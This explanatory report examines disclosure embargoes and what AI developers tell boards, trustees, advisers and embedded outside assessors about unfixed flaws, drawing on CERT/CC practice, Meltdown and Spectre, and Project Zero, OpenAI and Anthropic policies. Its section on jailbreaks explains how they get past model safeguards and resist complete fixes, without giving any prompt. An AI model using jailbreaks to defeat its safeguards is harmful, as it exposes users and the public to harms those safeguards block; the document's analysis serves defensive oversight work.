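# Disclosure embargoes and what AI developers tell their overseers about unfixed security flaws

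## What a disclosure embargo is, and why overseers are unusual recipients

A disclosure embargo is a limited period in which only an agreed group may know about a security flaw. The flaw is usually a vulnerability, a defect that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to prevent. Software companies use embargoes as part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or on an agreed date. Red Hat, which sells and supports open-source software, calls the embargo "a temporary, tactical head start for defenders" and favours keeping it under 30 days.

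AI developers hold secrets of this sort too, along with some that ordinary software companies don't have. They also answer to overseers, meaning the non-executive directors, trustees, advisers and outside reviewers who supervise the company without running it. The way coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) works makes it easy to include an engineer at another firm who needs to know about an unfixed flaw, but harder to include a trustee.

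### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher testing a file-sharing program finds that a stranger can open folders the owner has locked. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), she is the finder, the company that makes the program is the vendor, and everyone who runs it is a user or "deployer". A third party, called a coordinator, may manage the disclosure between the finder and the vendors. The main coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out the usual order of events.

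The researcher sends the vendor a report with enough technical detail for others to reproduce the flaw. If the vendor ignores her, or if several vendors have built the same faulty code into their products, she can take it to the coordinator instead. The embargo holds from the time she reports the flaw. An analyst at the vendor checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against the others in the queue. Engineers then write and test a patch, or a workaround if they can't patch it, and the researcher confirms that it works. Where several vendors share the flaw, the coordinator tries to keep them on one timetable, so that the first to publish doesn't expose the rest. People who only install patches can be told about the flaw later than the people who write them.

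On the release date, the vendor publishes the fix with an advisory describing the flaw, and the finder and the coordinator may publish their own. This ends the embargo, but the hospital and the student remain vulnerable until they install the patch, and attackers can now read the advisory too. CERT/CC lists deployment as a separate, final phase.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published in October 2026, describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. Two groups had thus found the same flaw before anyone published it, and nobody could rule out a third with worse intentions. PHP's maintainers, who look after its code, led the fixes and the release. Cloudflare, whose network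 sits in front of many websites, could not repair PHP but was among the partners that helped prepare protections for sites running it ahead of disclosure. OpenAI then drew a five-stage response plan from the episode. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan leaves maintainers to decide who learns first.

### The argument that produced the compromise

Some security researchers have long held that whoever finds a flaw should tell everyone at once, a position known as full disclosure. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, so users deserve to know too and can at least switch the program off. They also argue that publicity embarrasses slow vendors into acting. In the 1990s, researchers tired of unanswered reports posted their findings to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, more or less for that reason. Red Hat gives the standard reply that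 publishing a flaw before a patch exists gives attackers a window in which users are defenceless.

Vendors tended to prefer silence until they were ready. Silence avoids giving attackers easy instructions for exploiting a flaw, but a vendor with no deadline has little reason to hurry, and customers who don't know about the flaw can't protect themselves.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise that gives the vendor a period of secrecy to fix the flaw and the finder a date, often 90 days after her report, on which she may publish whether or not the fix is ready. CERT/CC began work in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and according to its *CERT Guide to CVD* it has coordinated disclosures ever since. CERT/CC's definition of CVD includes eventually telling the public, which rules out permanent secrecy.

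A disclosure embargo works because the person who found the flaw is outside the vendor and can publish the details if the vendor stalls. Without an outside finder, the vendor is bound to the disclosure date only by its own promise.

### The people who oversee AI developers

Board committees have the most direct power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that is responsible for safety and security practices across OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee, which then had four members, could halt the release of a model it found unsafe. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced his appointment to the committee in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes the committee's job as overseeing risk management. Anthropic's board also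 has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are independent of management and investors and, as Anthropic (2026) states, hold no equity. The trust can elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees that October: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, as chair; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One seat was empty. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks.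 But their main power is choosing directors, so a trustee who learned of an unfixed flaw would mostly use that knowledge to judge whether the board was doing its job. Outsiders can't easily look up what the trustees have a right to hear. The trust agreement wasn't public when loops wrote *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a description posted to the forum LessWrong shortly before the share filing.

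Advisory councils can ask questions and give opinions, but they usually can't block anything. OpenAI has several, including its Mission Advisory Council. In October 2026, a group of dismissed safety researchers addressed a letter to that council and two other bodies because, they wrote, those bodies hold "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, is good evidence that the council exists, but not of what it can do. Other councils have narrower roles. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group that advises on healthy use of its products, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* introduced one that guides how the company reviews and communicates AI results. Neither is a security body. The closest was the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group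 of experienced cyber defenders that OpenAI said in December 2025 it would establish.

Outside reviewers work for other organisations and examine the company under contract. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site from early December to study OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, the tests OpenAI uses to catch behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay of four months by six people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot looks much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce agrees that the two are not comparable.

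If a reviewer of this kind discovers a flaw itself, it is the finder and ordinary CVD applies, with the AI developer as the vendor. OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors already ask for time to fix findings before publication, as a vendor would, Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). If the developer found the flaw first, the reviewer has to wait for someone to mention it.

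### Jailbreaks, infrastructure weaknesses and breaches

The meaning of "fixed" is fairly clear for the file-sharing program but less clear for much of what an AI developer might need to report.

A weakness in an AI developer's infrastructure is the closest match to the flaws that disclosure embargoes usually cover. The developer runs servers, accounts and internal tools, any of which may contain a vulnerability, and the weakness is fixed once staff have corrected every affected machine and checked that nobody broke in before the fix. But if the fault lies in another company's product, the AI developer only deploys that product and may know about the flaw under an embargo that someone else set. Red Hat accepts such terms from outsiders who report flaws, to keep their trust. An AI developer in the same position may not be free to tell its own directors everything it knows.

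A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers usually can't fix a jailbreak by replacing a faulty line of code. They can retrain the model or add filters so that the known prompts stop working, but a variation may still succeed. How well a jailbreak has been fixed is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how much effort an attack now takes and how much harm it still unlocks. Deploying a fix is easier than for ordinary software, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because one change reaches every user.

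The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found that companies receiving such reports don't by default pass them on, so the finder has to notify each developer herself. She may also struggle to work out where to send each report. The study compared 12 reporting systems and found that they differ on what counts as a reportable flaw. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack, admits three to its vulnerability programme and sends content violations to other channels. If a company files jailbreaks under content policy and its board gets security briefings from the security team, those briefings could leave out a serious jailbreak.

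A breach has already happened, so Longpre and colleagues would class it as an incident, which they define as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A vulnerability is a condition that may lead to an incident. Closing the security hole doesn't undo a breach or retrieve copied files. At most, "fixed" means that the company has removed the intruder, shut the way in, worked out what the intruder took and told the people affected. Secrecy also serves a different purpose after a breach than it does for an unpatched flaw. It protects an investigation, perhaps by keeping the intruder from realising that anyone has noticed, and there is no patch release to end it.

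### Deciding without fixing

CERT/CC's table of who does what in disclosure lists the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor, the coordinator and the deployer. Neither Kolter nor Bernanke would fit any of these roles. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* ties the timing of each notification during an embargo to the recipient's answer to the question "What do I need to do in response to this knowledge?" An engineer would answer that she needs to write the patch, but a director has no patch to write or servers to update.

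CERT/CC warns that each extra party told about an embargoed flaw makes a leak more likely, particularly if that party isn't used to handling embargoed information. Many overseers of AI developers have demanding jobs elsewhere. Narasimhan runs a drug company. Christiano advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he recuses himself from all matters concerning OpenAI. A security team deciding which few people to tell would hesitate over both roles, though neither is a reason to distrust the man who holds it.

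Yet an overseer may face decisions that no engineer can take. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak a week before a model's launch, and the engineers expect to need a month to weaken it. Kolter's committee exists to settle questions like whether to launch anyway, but it can't settle this one unless someone tells it about the jailbreak. Directors who approve money for a new data centre, or trustees who choose the next director, could be in a similar position after a serious breach. So CERT/CC's question has an answer for overseers, but one that concerns the company rather than the code. This suggests that they could often manage with a notice (a message that a flaw exists, how serious it is and when the fix is due) without the technical detail.

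A harder problem is that the company's management decides whether to tell the overseer about a flaw, and how much to say. When an AI developer's own staff discover a jailbreak, the finder and the vendor are the same organisation, which is often the deployer as well. No outsider knows about the flaw, so no outsider can set a date for disclosing it.

Even a company that invites scrutiny keeps much of the control over what its reviewers see and publish. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the individual reviewers, rules on each request for more access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently,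 according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

In return, Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This gives the committee a source of information besides management, which is rare and valuable. But OpenAI describes these first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards, so a security flaw in the company's network would probably fall outside them.

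Employees could in principle inform overseers themselves, since they often know about a flaw before any director does. The letter from Korbak and colleagues shows how uncertain this can be. They say that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies while they worked with outside reviewers on an incident investigation, and that each of them acted within the rules as they understood them. They asked the company to clarify how staff may work with external safety organisations.

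## Who is told: need-to-know lists and handling rules

An embargo usually starts with one person, the finder. Each person told after that may help to repair the flaw or limit the damage, but could also leak it. The rule in CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* is to keep the group as small as possible while still dealing with the flaw adequately. People agree that the engineers who write the patch belong in the group, but argue about everyone else. In 2018 they argued about it before Congress, after a few large companies had kept flaws in billions of computer chips secret from the US government for half a year.

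### Who joins, and in what order

Art Manion, who then managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, described the usual order to a Senate committee that July (Manion, 2018, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*). The companies that made the faulty component hear first, since they can repair it at the source, followed by the companies that build it into their own products. For a processor flaw, that means the chip maker and then the makers of operating systems, because the repair generally needs changes to both. Big cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure may also hear before the public does, but Manion called such cases rare.

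Deployers are usually told last, but CERT/CC makes an exception for service providers that can put a protection in place before the patch exists, especially when the flaw threatens the network that will deliver the patch. It also warns that, in fairness, anyone who tells one hosting company but not its rival needs a reason.

A company's disclosure policy can also be a reason to tell it later. Suppose an embargo has three weeks left and one vendor's policy is to publish whatever it learns within seven days. One option in CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* is to wait two weeks before telling that vendor.

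Under the same guidance, every known vendor of the affected software should be invited to join the embargo, and others may be invited where necessary. CERT/CC has seen deployers, subject experts and government agencies with regulatory powers take part. So supervisors have been on embargo lists before, although they supervised an industry from outside and didn't sit on a company's board. New recipients agree to the embargo before they see the report. Their promise is social, with no contract behind it, and the main penalty for breaking it is exclusion from later cases. A director is usually bound more firmly, by a legal duty of confidentiality to the company.

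Some open-source projects keep a standing list of organisations to tell about flaws before the public. One is Xen, software that lets one physical server run many virtual ones. Xen Project's public *Security policy* names the organisations on its list and explains how to join. A company that only uses Xen counts as large enough to join if it runs about 300,000 virtual machines. Applicants write to a public mailing list, with links that prove they qualify. The project also removes members, including Intel in 2015 after a membership review.

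The private list for Linux distributors is harder to join. Openwall's (2017) criteria require a distributor that only repackages another's product to explain convincingly how membership would help it release fixes sooner. A company director would not qualify, because directors don't release fixes.

### What recipients promise

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source software for running cloud services, offers its projects a short template called the *Embargo Policy*. Recipients may not publish, share or hint at the information before the agreed date without explicit approval from the list. Anyone who leaks information must tell the project's security contacts exactly what got out and who received it. The project then reviews the leak to avoid repeating the mistake.

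Anyone who violates the policy immediately loses their place on the list. The template is unclear on whether an honest mistake counts as a violation. If it does, the person who made the mistake, and so knows the most about it, has a good reason not to report it.

Under CNCF's ban on hints, a head of security would need the list's approval before telling a director that "something serious is coming, but I can't say what." Xen is less strict. Its members may tell their users that an issue exists and give its reference number and planned disclosure date, but they may not describe its nature or impact. This is close to a notice an overseer could use, but it omits the severity, which an overseer would probably ask about first.

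Forwarding the original message to a director would be much worse than hinting at the flaw. The template in CNCF's *Notice of Embargo* includes a severity rating, a timeline, and a space for the exact commands that reproduce the problem. Engineers need those commands to test a patch, but a director has no use for them, and anyone who broke into the director's inbox could use them to exploit the flaw.

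Many security teams mark messages with standard labels from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* instead of writing terms for each case. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the protocol. The sender picks the label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender for permission.

| Label | Who may have the information |
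|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients where they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community of peers, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels aren't legally binding, as CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, points out. They also fit some overseers poorly. FIRST defines an organisation as people who share a formal affiliation and follow common policies. A non-executive director probably fits that definition. A member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who is independent of the company's management, is harder to place. An outside reviewer employed by another lab doesn't fit, and isn't a "client" either, which FIRST defines as someone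 who receives security services from the organisation. Even a director who clearly belongs to the organisation may see an AMBER message only if they need to know what's in it, and FIRST ties that need to protecting the organisation and its clients and preventing further harm.

### The cost of one more recipient

The case for short lists is that each added recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of n recipients independently has probability p of leaking during the embargo, all of them keep the secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, CERT/CC calculates a risk of about 1% for ten parties, 10% for a hundred, and 63% for a thousand. Some lists are even longer. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in Log4j, logging software used in a vast number of products.

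An AI developer deciding whether to inform a director has a much shorter list. If 40 engineers know about a flaw and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is 18.2%. Adding one director raises it to 18.6%, and adding eight raises it to 21.4%.

Nobody has measured p well. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified. That suggests p is low, though he could count only the leaks he had heard about.

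Giving everyone the same p is unrealistic. An engineer who handles embargoes every month has secure channels and plenty of practice, while a director may read board papers at an airport on another company's account. If the director's chance of leaking is 5%, adding that one person raises the total from 18.2% to 22.3%, which is worse than adding eight people as careful as the engineers. But a director who has heard only that a flaw exists can't leak how to exploit it, and the formula doesn't account for this because it treats every leak as equally bad.

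The formula's assumption that the risks are independent is also weak. Forty engineers probably share one chat system, so a single intruder could read everything they know. When risks overlap like this, the chance of a leak is lower than the formula gives for the same p, and adding a forty-first engineer to the chat raises it very little. A director with a separate email account adds another way for the information to leak.

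The risk of a leak also depends on how long the embargo lasts. If the risk builds up steadily over a 30-day embargo, ending it a day early would more than offset the risk of telling one extra director who is as careful as the engineers. Ending it five days early would offset the risk of telling eight. CERT/CC likewise considers a shorter embargo a more reliable protection than a shorter list. A security team that doesn't tell its board for fear of leaks, but then lets the patch slip by a month, has its priorities wrong.

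### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are a group of flaws in how modern processors work ahead to save time. A malicious program could use them to read other programs' memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Cloud companies were especially exposed because their customers share machines.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported these flaws in June 2017. According to MacRumors (2018), Google's parent company Alphabet told Congress that the team had informed the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM and given them its usual 90 days before disclosure. The fix took longer. Intel (2018) wrote to four House committee and subcommittee chairmen that Google had extended the disclosure date to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on the fix.

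A core group first developed the fixes for Meltdown and Spectre. Intel then told certain computer makers and cloud providers under a confidentiality agreement, and says it gave each customer only the information it needed. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business, reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo and Alibaba knew in advance. Senator John Thune said at a hearing that Huawei did too, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

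The US government did not know about the flaws until a British technology site published the story on 2 January, a week before the planned date. The companies confirmed it the next day. The Department of Homeland Security and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the news, and the White House's top cybersecurity official wrote that the National Security Agency hadn't known either.

SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that seven companies answered the letters the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent on 24 January. Intel replied that before the leak it had told only companies that could help protect users. It argued that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without speeding up a fix. It made the same argument about operators of critical infrastructure, whose control systems it judged to be at low risk. It had planned to brief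 governments shortly before 9 January, but the news got out first.

Manion reported that vendors give fairness as another reason. Governments are customers and regulators, and a company that sells worldwide has to decide which of them to tell. He mentioned a Microsoft programme that gives some governments five days' warning of a disclosure. Even that warning would have come too late for Meltdown and Spectre, which leaked six days early.

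At the July hearing, senators wanted the industry to change how it notifies others, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). In a letter to CERT/CC, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), Thune and Representative Greg Walden also argued that late notice is dangerous for companies that have to test patches at length before installing them.

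Intel's critics have a good but not overwhelming case. Many protections were ready when the story broke, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon could quickly tell cloud customers that they were largely safe. A former NSA employee thought it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's talks with its Chinese partners, but Alibaba said the idea that it had shared information with the authorities was baseless, and researchers found no sign of misuse. However, smaller cloud companies started six months behind their rivals, and one was still testing its fix on 19 January. Homeland Security's response team initially pointed the public to an advisory that recommended replacing the chip. Some hurried patches made computers unstable or prevented them from starting, which Manion attributed partly to a lack of lead time.

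Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had leaned too far towards preventing leaks and could have told more vendors and the government under existing practice. CERT/CC was among the organisations left out, so he wasn't neutral, but he also conceded in his testimony that a wider list would have made an early leak more likely.

Intel's directors may not have known either. In the California Court of Appeal's *Tola v. Bryant* (2022), shareholders alleged that no board or committee meeting had discussed the flaws between June 2017 and 8 January 2018, and that the defendants admitted this. Their complaint also alleged that directors on the audit committee had known since June, so the case never established what the directors knew. The board held a special meeting by telephone within a week of the story breaking, and on 17 January it created a subcommittee solely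 for cybersecurity.

The shareholders lost before trial. Delaware law, which governed the case, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system for reporting serious risks to them. Intel had an audit committee for this, and the judges held that seven months without a discussion didn't by itself show bad faith. They contrasted Intel with an ice cream maker in a case where three people died. Its managers had found dangerous bacteria in its factories for years, but the board had no procedure for hearing about food safety. The ruling is about when shareholders may sue, so it is a poor guide to what a careful board should want to hear. But it shows that management can probably keep an embargoed flaw from the board for months without making the directors liable, if there is a way for serious risks to reach the board.

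### Share trading during an embargo

Holding embargoed information can restrict what a person may do. Someone with important non-public information about a company generally can't trade its shares based on that information. US executives often deal with this by setting up an automatic plan that schedules their sales in advance.

Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, adopted instructions for selling his Intel stock on 30 October 2017, four months after Google reported the flaws. On 29 November he sold $39 million in shares and options, netting nearly $25 million, according to *Senators Urge SEC, DOJ to Investigate Intel CEO’s Stock Sales* (Office of Senator Jack Reed). Fortune (2018) reported that he kept only the minimum holding Intel required. Intel maintained that the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a pre-arranged plan. Axios' *Intel CEO's big stock sale raises questions*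 (2018) explains that this answer was incomplete because an executive may usually sell under an existing plan while holding inside information, but changing the plan while holding it is treated differently.

Reed and another senator, John Kennedy, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice to investigate. Neither agency appears to have brought charges over the sale. Shareholders filed a federal class action in March 2018, according to Courthouse News. Krzanich resigned that June, but Pressman (2018), in *Intel CEO Resigns After ‘Consensual Relationship’ With Employee*, attributes this to a past relationship with an employee that broke company rules. The Tola case involved similar allegations against Intel's chairman and finance chief. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that these two couldn't be impartial, without deciding whether they had done anything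 wrong.

Consumers sued Intel for selling chips during an embargo when it knew they were flawed, and the court dismissed the last of their claims in July 2022. By then they had dropped the theory that Intel extended the embargo to get through the holiday season. According to Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo* (2022), the court ruled that selling during a normal embargo while knowing more than the buyer wasn't enough to count as unfair. The post was written by lawyers who defend companies in such suits and who welcomed the result.

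AI developers will face the trading problem as they sell shares to the public, which Anthropic has filed to do. A director who hears about a serious unfixed flaw may have to stop trading until it becomes public, but may not be able to tell whether the flaw is serious enough to require this. Intel said at first that it expected no material financial effect, yet its shares fell by about $4 within days, at least temporarily. The safest course is to record when each overseer learns of a flaw and block their trades from that moment. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, but they may own shares in its customers or suppliers. Overseers therefore have a selfish but respectable reason to prefer not to hear about flaws that don't concern their job.

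### Whether an overseer needs to know

On one view, only people who can help fix a flaw need to know about it. Red Hat shares details only with people essential to the repair, and Intel defended its list to Congress for much the same reason. This rule is attractive because anyone can check whether a person is able to write, test or install the fix. It also excludes favoured customers, curious executives and people who expect to be told because of their status.

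CERT/CC accepts the rule for simple cases but has found that it fails in others, such as when a flaw affects public safety or when the vendors don't understand its consequences on their own. Meltdown and Spectre showed that the rule also fails when repair isn't the only useful response to a flaw. Homeland Security couldn't have repaired the processors, but it had to tell the public what to do, and its early advice was poor because it had no time to prepare.

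The rival view is that people need to know about a flaw if it could change a decision they make. This fits overseers much better, but it could let in almost everyone. A hospital could decide to disconnect its computers, and a pension fund could decide to sell its shares. This view is usable only if it is limited to decisions that must be made before the flaw becomes public and that nobody already on the list can make. A hospital's claim also fails because warning one customer puts the others at a disadvantage, which informing a director does not do.

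Management will usually judge whether a flaw meets those limits, but a committee can partly protect itself by listing in advance the decisions for which it expects to be told about open flaws, starting with the release of a new model.

The first argument gives a director on a committee that can halt a release only a very weak claim to be told, because a board can approve more engineers or delay a launch to give them time. The second argument gives her a strong claim in the earlier example of a universal jailbreak found a week before launch. If the same jailbreak is found when no release or large purchase is pending, she has little to decide and could hear about it in the next regular report. Her claim doesn't automatically extend to the other directors, and a company could send the first warning to one director who serves as a contact.

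A trustee who appoints directors has a weaker claim to be told during most embargoes. One flaw, fixed on time, shouldn't change anyone's view of who belongs on the board. A pattern would matter to the trustee, such as fixes that keep running late or management repeatedly telling the board after the event, but it is still visible after the embargoes have ended. Xen's security team similarly discloses its controversial private decisions once the embargo is over. The need is more urgent if the trustee is about to choose a director while a serious breach is unresolved, or has grounds to think that management is hiding a flaw from the board. In the second case, nobody else may be in a position to act.

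Under the first argument, even an advisor with no powers may qualify to be told about a flaw if he has the right skills. CERT/CC includes subject experts among possible recipients because the people who best understand a flaw sometimes work elsewhere. An experienced cyber defender on an advisory council, for example, might help with a network weakness that no one on the board understands. He would join the list by name, for that flaw only, and his membership of the council would not entitle the other members to join. Under the second argument, he needs to know only if a director who has a decision to make asks for his advice first, because he has no decision of his own.

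A director with ties to an investor or a competitor has the same vote as any other director and, on paper, the same need to know, but might pass the information on. An investor could trade on it. A competitor could learn how badly a rival's launch is going, or its own model could be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. In that last case, the competitor's security team may well need to know, but it should hear through the ordinary disclosure process rather than from a board member.

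CERT/CC advises telling known leakers late or, in the extreme case, letting them find out when everyone else does. A conflict of interest is weaker evidence that someone will leak than a record of leaking, so a better first step is for a director with a conflict to step aside from the decision that the flaw affects. She then no longer needs the information for that decision. The other directors should decide whether a conflict exists, because management could easily call a director conflicted to keep an awkward question from the board.

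## How long secrecy lasts: deadlines, extensions and early release

Every embargo needs an end date, and finders and vendors have long disagreed about who should choose it. For more than a decade before Google set up Project Zero, the team that reported Meltdown and Spectre, its researchers let vendors choose. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero now tells each vendor, in its first report, when it will publish.

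### Why finders set the date in advance

A vendor pays to repair a flaw, but its users suffer most of the harm if an attacker finds the flaw first, so the vendor has little incentive to hurry. If the vendor also controls the disclosure date, it decides when customers learn of its mistake, and it will rarely find a convenient time to tell them. A deadline pushes the vendor to act sooner, because after 90 days its customers will know about the flaw and expect a patch.

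Delay is harmful mainly because people other than the finder and the vendor can learn about the flaw. Project Zero has growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the flaws that defenders report. If other people find a flaw at a steady rate of λ per day, the chance that at least one of them has found it by day T is 1 − e^(−λT). If λ is one in 500 (an invented figure), the chance is 16% by day 90 and 35% by day 216, which is how long the Meltdown and Spectre embargo lasted.

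Setting the deadline before anyone has looked into the repair treats vendors alike and avoids arguments over each flaw. If finders negotiated each date, almost any request for more time would sound reasonable, because the vendor knows much more than the finder about how hard the repair will be. Vendors also have to believe that the finder will publish on time. Google has extended Project Zero's deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Very short deadlines are apparently hard to keep, since four of the ten cases involved flaws that attackers were already using, for which the deadline is seven days. Three of those four flaws stayed secret for 98 days or more.

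Vendors have mostly met the 90-day deadline. From February 2015, when Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period, to July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Schoen (2022) counted only one missed deadline in 2021. These are good results, but Project Zero is reporting on a deadline it set itself. It also concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those with no deadline, so some of these quick fixes may have delayed fixes for flaws that other people found.

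Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that it usually publishes only one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, and that anyone skilled enough to find the rest could probably have managed without its help. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This defense is plausible for the flaws that Project Zero looks for, but much less so for a jailbreak, because the text of the prompt may be the whole attack.

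### Current policies

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* set deadlines, but OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies cover flaws the companies find in other people's software. Dahlman's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a message to a public security mailing list, gave the maximum embargo for the private Linux distributors' list. CERT/CC's traditional default is 45 days.

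| Policy | Clock starts | Length | Grounds for more time | Grounds for earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days to release a patch; details follow 30 days after a patch that arrives in time, or on day 90 if there is none | Up to 14 days if the patch will arrive within them; 3 days if attackers are using the flaw | Agreement with the vendor; active exploitation cuts the 90 days to 7 |
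| CERT/CC | First report to the vendor | 45 days, with or without a patch | Exceptional cases, such as a flaw in a shared technical standard | Active exploitation or an especially serious threat |
| Private Linux distributors' list | Report to the list | 14 days at most | None past the maximum | Any earlier date, since 14 days is only a ceiling |
| OpenAI | No clock | No fixed length; OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent | Not needed | Active exploitation; a vendor that is unreachable or too slow; protection of users or the public; a legal duty |
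| Anthropic | Report to the vendor or maintainer | 90 days for reports before 1 January 2027; from then on, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | From 2027: 14 days if a fix is progressing; 7 if attackers are using the flaw; longer in exceptional cases | Release of a patch; from 2027, active exploitation cuts the period to 7 days |

The distributors' limit is short partly because many distributors only have to package a fix that someone else has written. Deadlines are also shorter once attackers are using a flaw. Google's reason is that attackers compromise more devices or accounts each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched.

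OpenAI's policy lets it react to circumstances, but a slow vendor can't tell how long OpenAI will wait before disclosing a flaw. The vendor therefore has some reason to hurry but no date to plan around.

From January, the length of Anthropic's deadline will depend on the flaw's severity, so it matters who rates it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Anthropic will generally defer to the maintainer, which is sensible but lets the maintainer gain 15 days by choosing a lower rating. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

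### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them, long before publishing their details. Each notice lists the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days expire. Willis (2025), who announced the change as a trial, explained that fixes were getting stuck between companies. For example, a chip maker might repair a driver, but the phone makers that use it might take months to pass the repair on to customers. An early notice gives the phone makers a reason to ask about the fix. It also reaches all of them at once, whereas Project Zero had found that sharing full reports with selected companies led to leaks and slower patches.

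Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". Every large program contains flaws, so attackers learn little from hearing that someone has found one.

This is less true of small programs, as the commenter woodruffw argued in *Project Zero* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News. The image software libpng had 41 changes in the three months to 29 July 2025, and at least 25 of them didn't touch the code. If Project Zero had announced a libpng flaw on 1 May, an attacker looking for the fix would have had at most 16 changes to read. Another commenter recalled a blogger's vague warning that spring about a program called atop. The warning set off speculation and harassment of the developers, which died down only when she published details the next day. Others welcomed the notices, since a customer who hears that a product has a flaw can at least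 shield it from the internet.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no severity rating could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when competitors' products lose people's trust.

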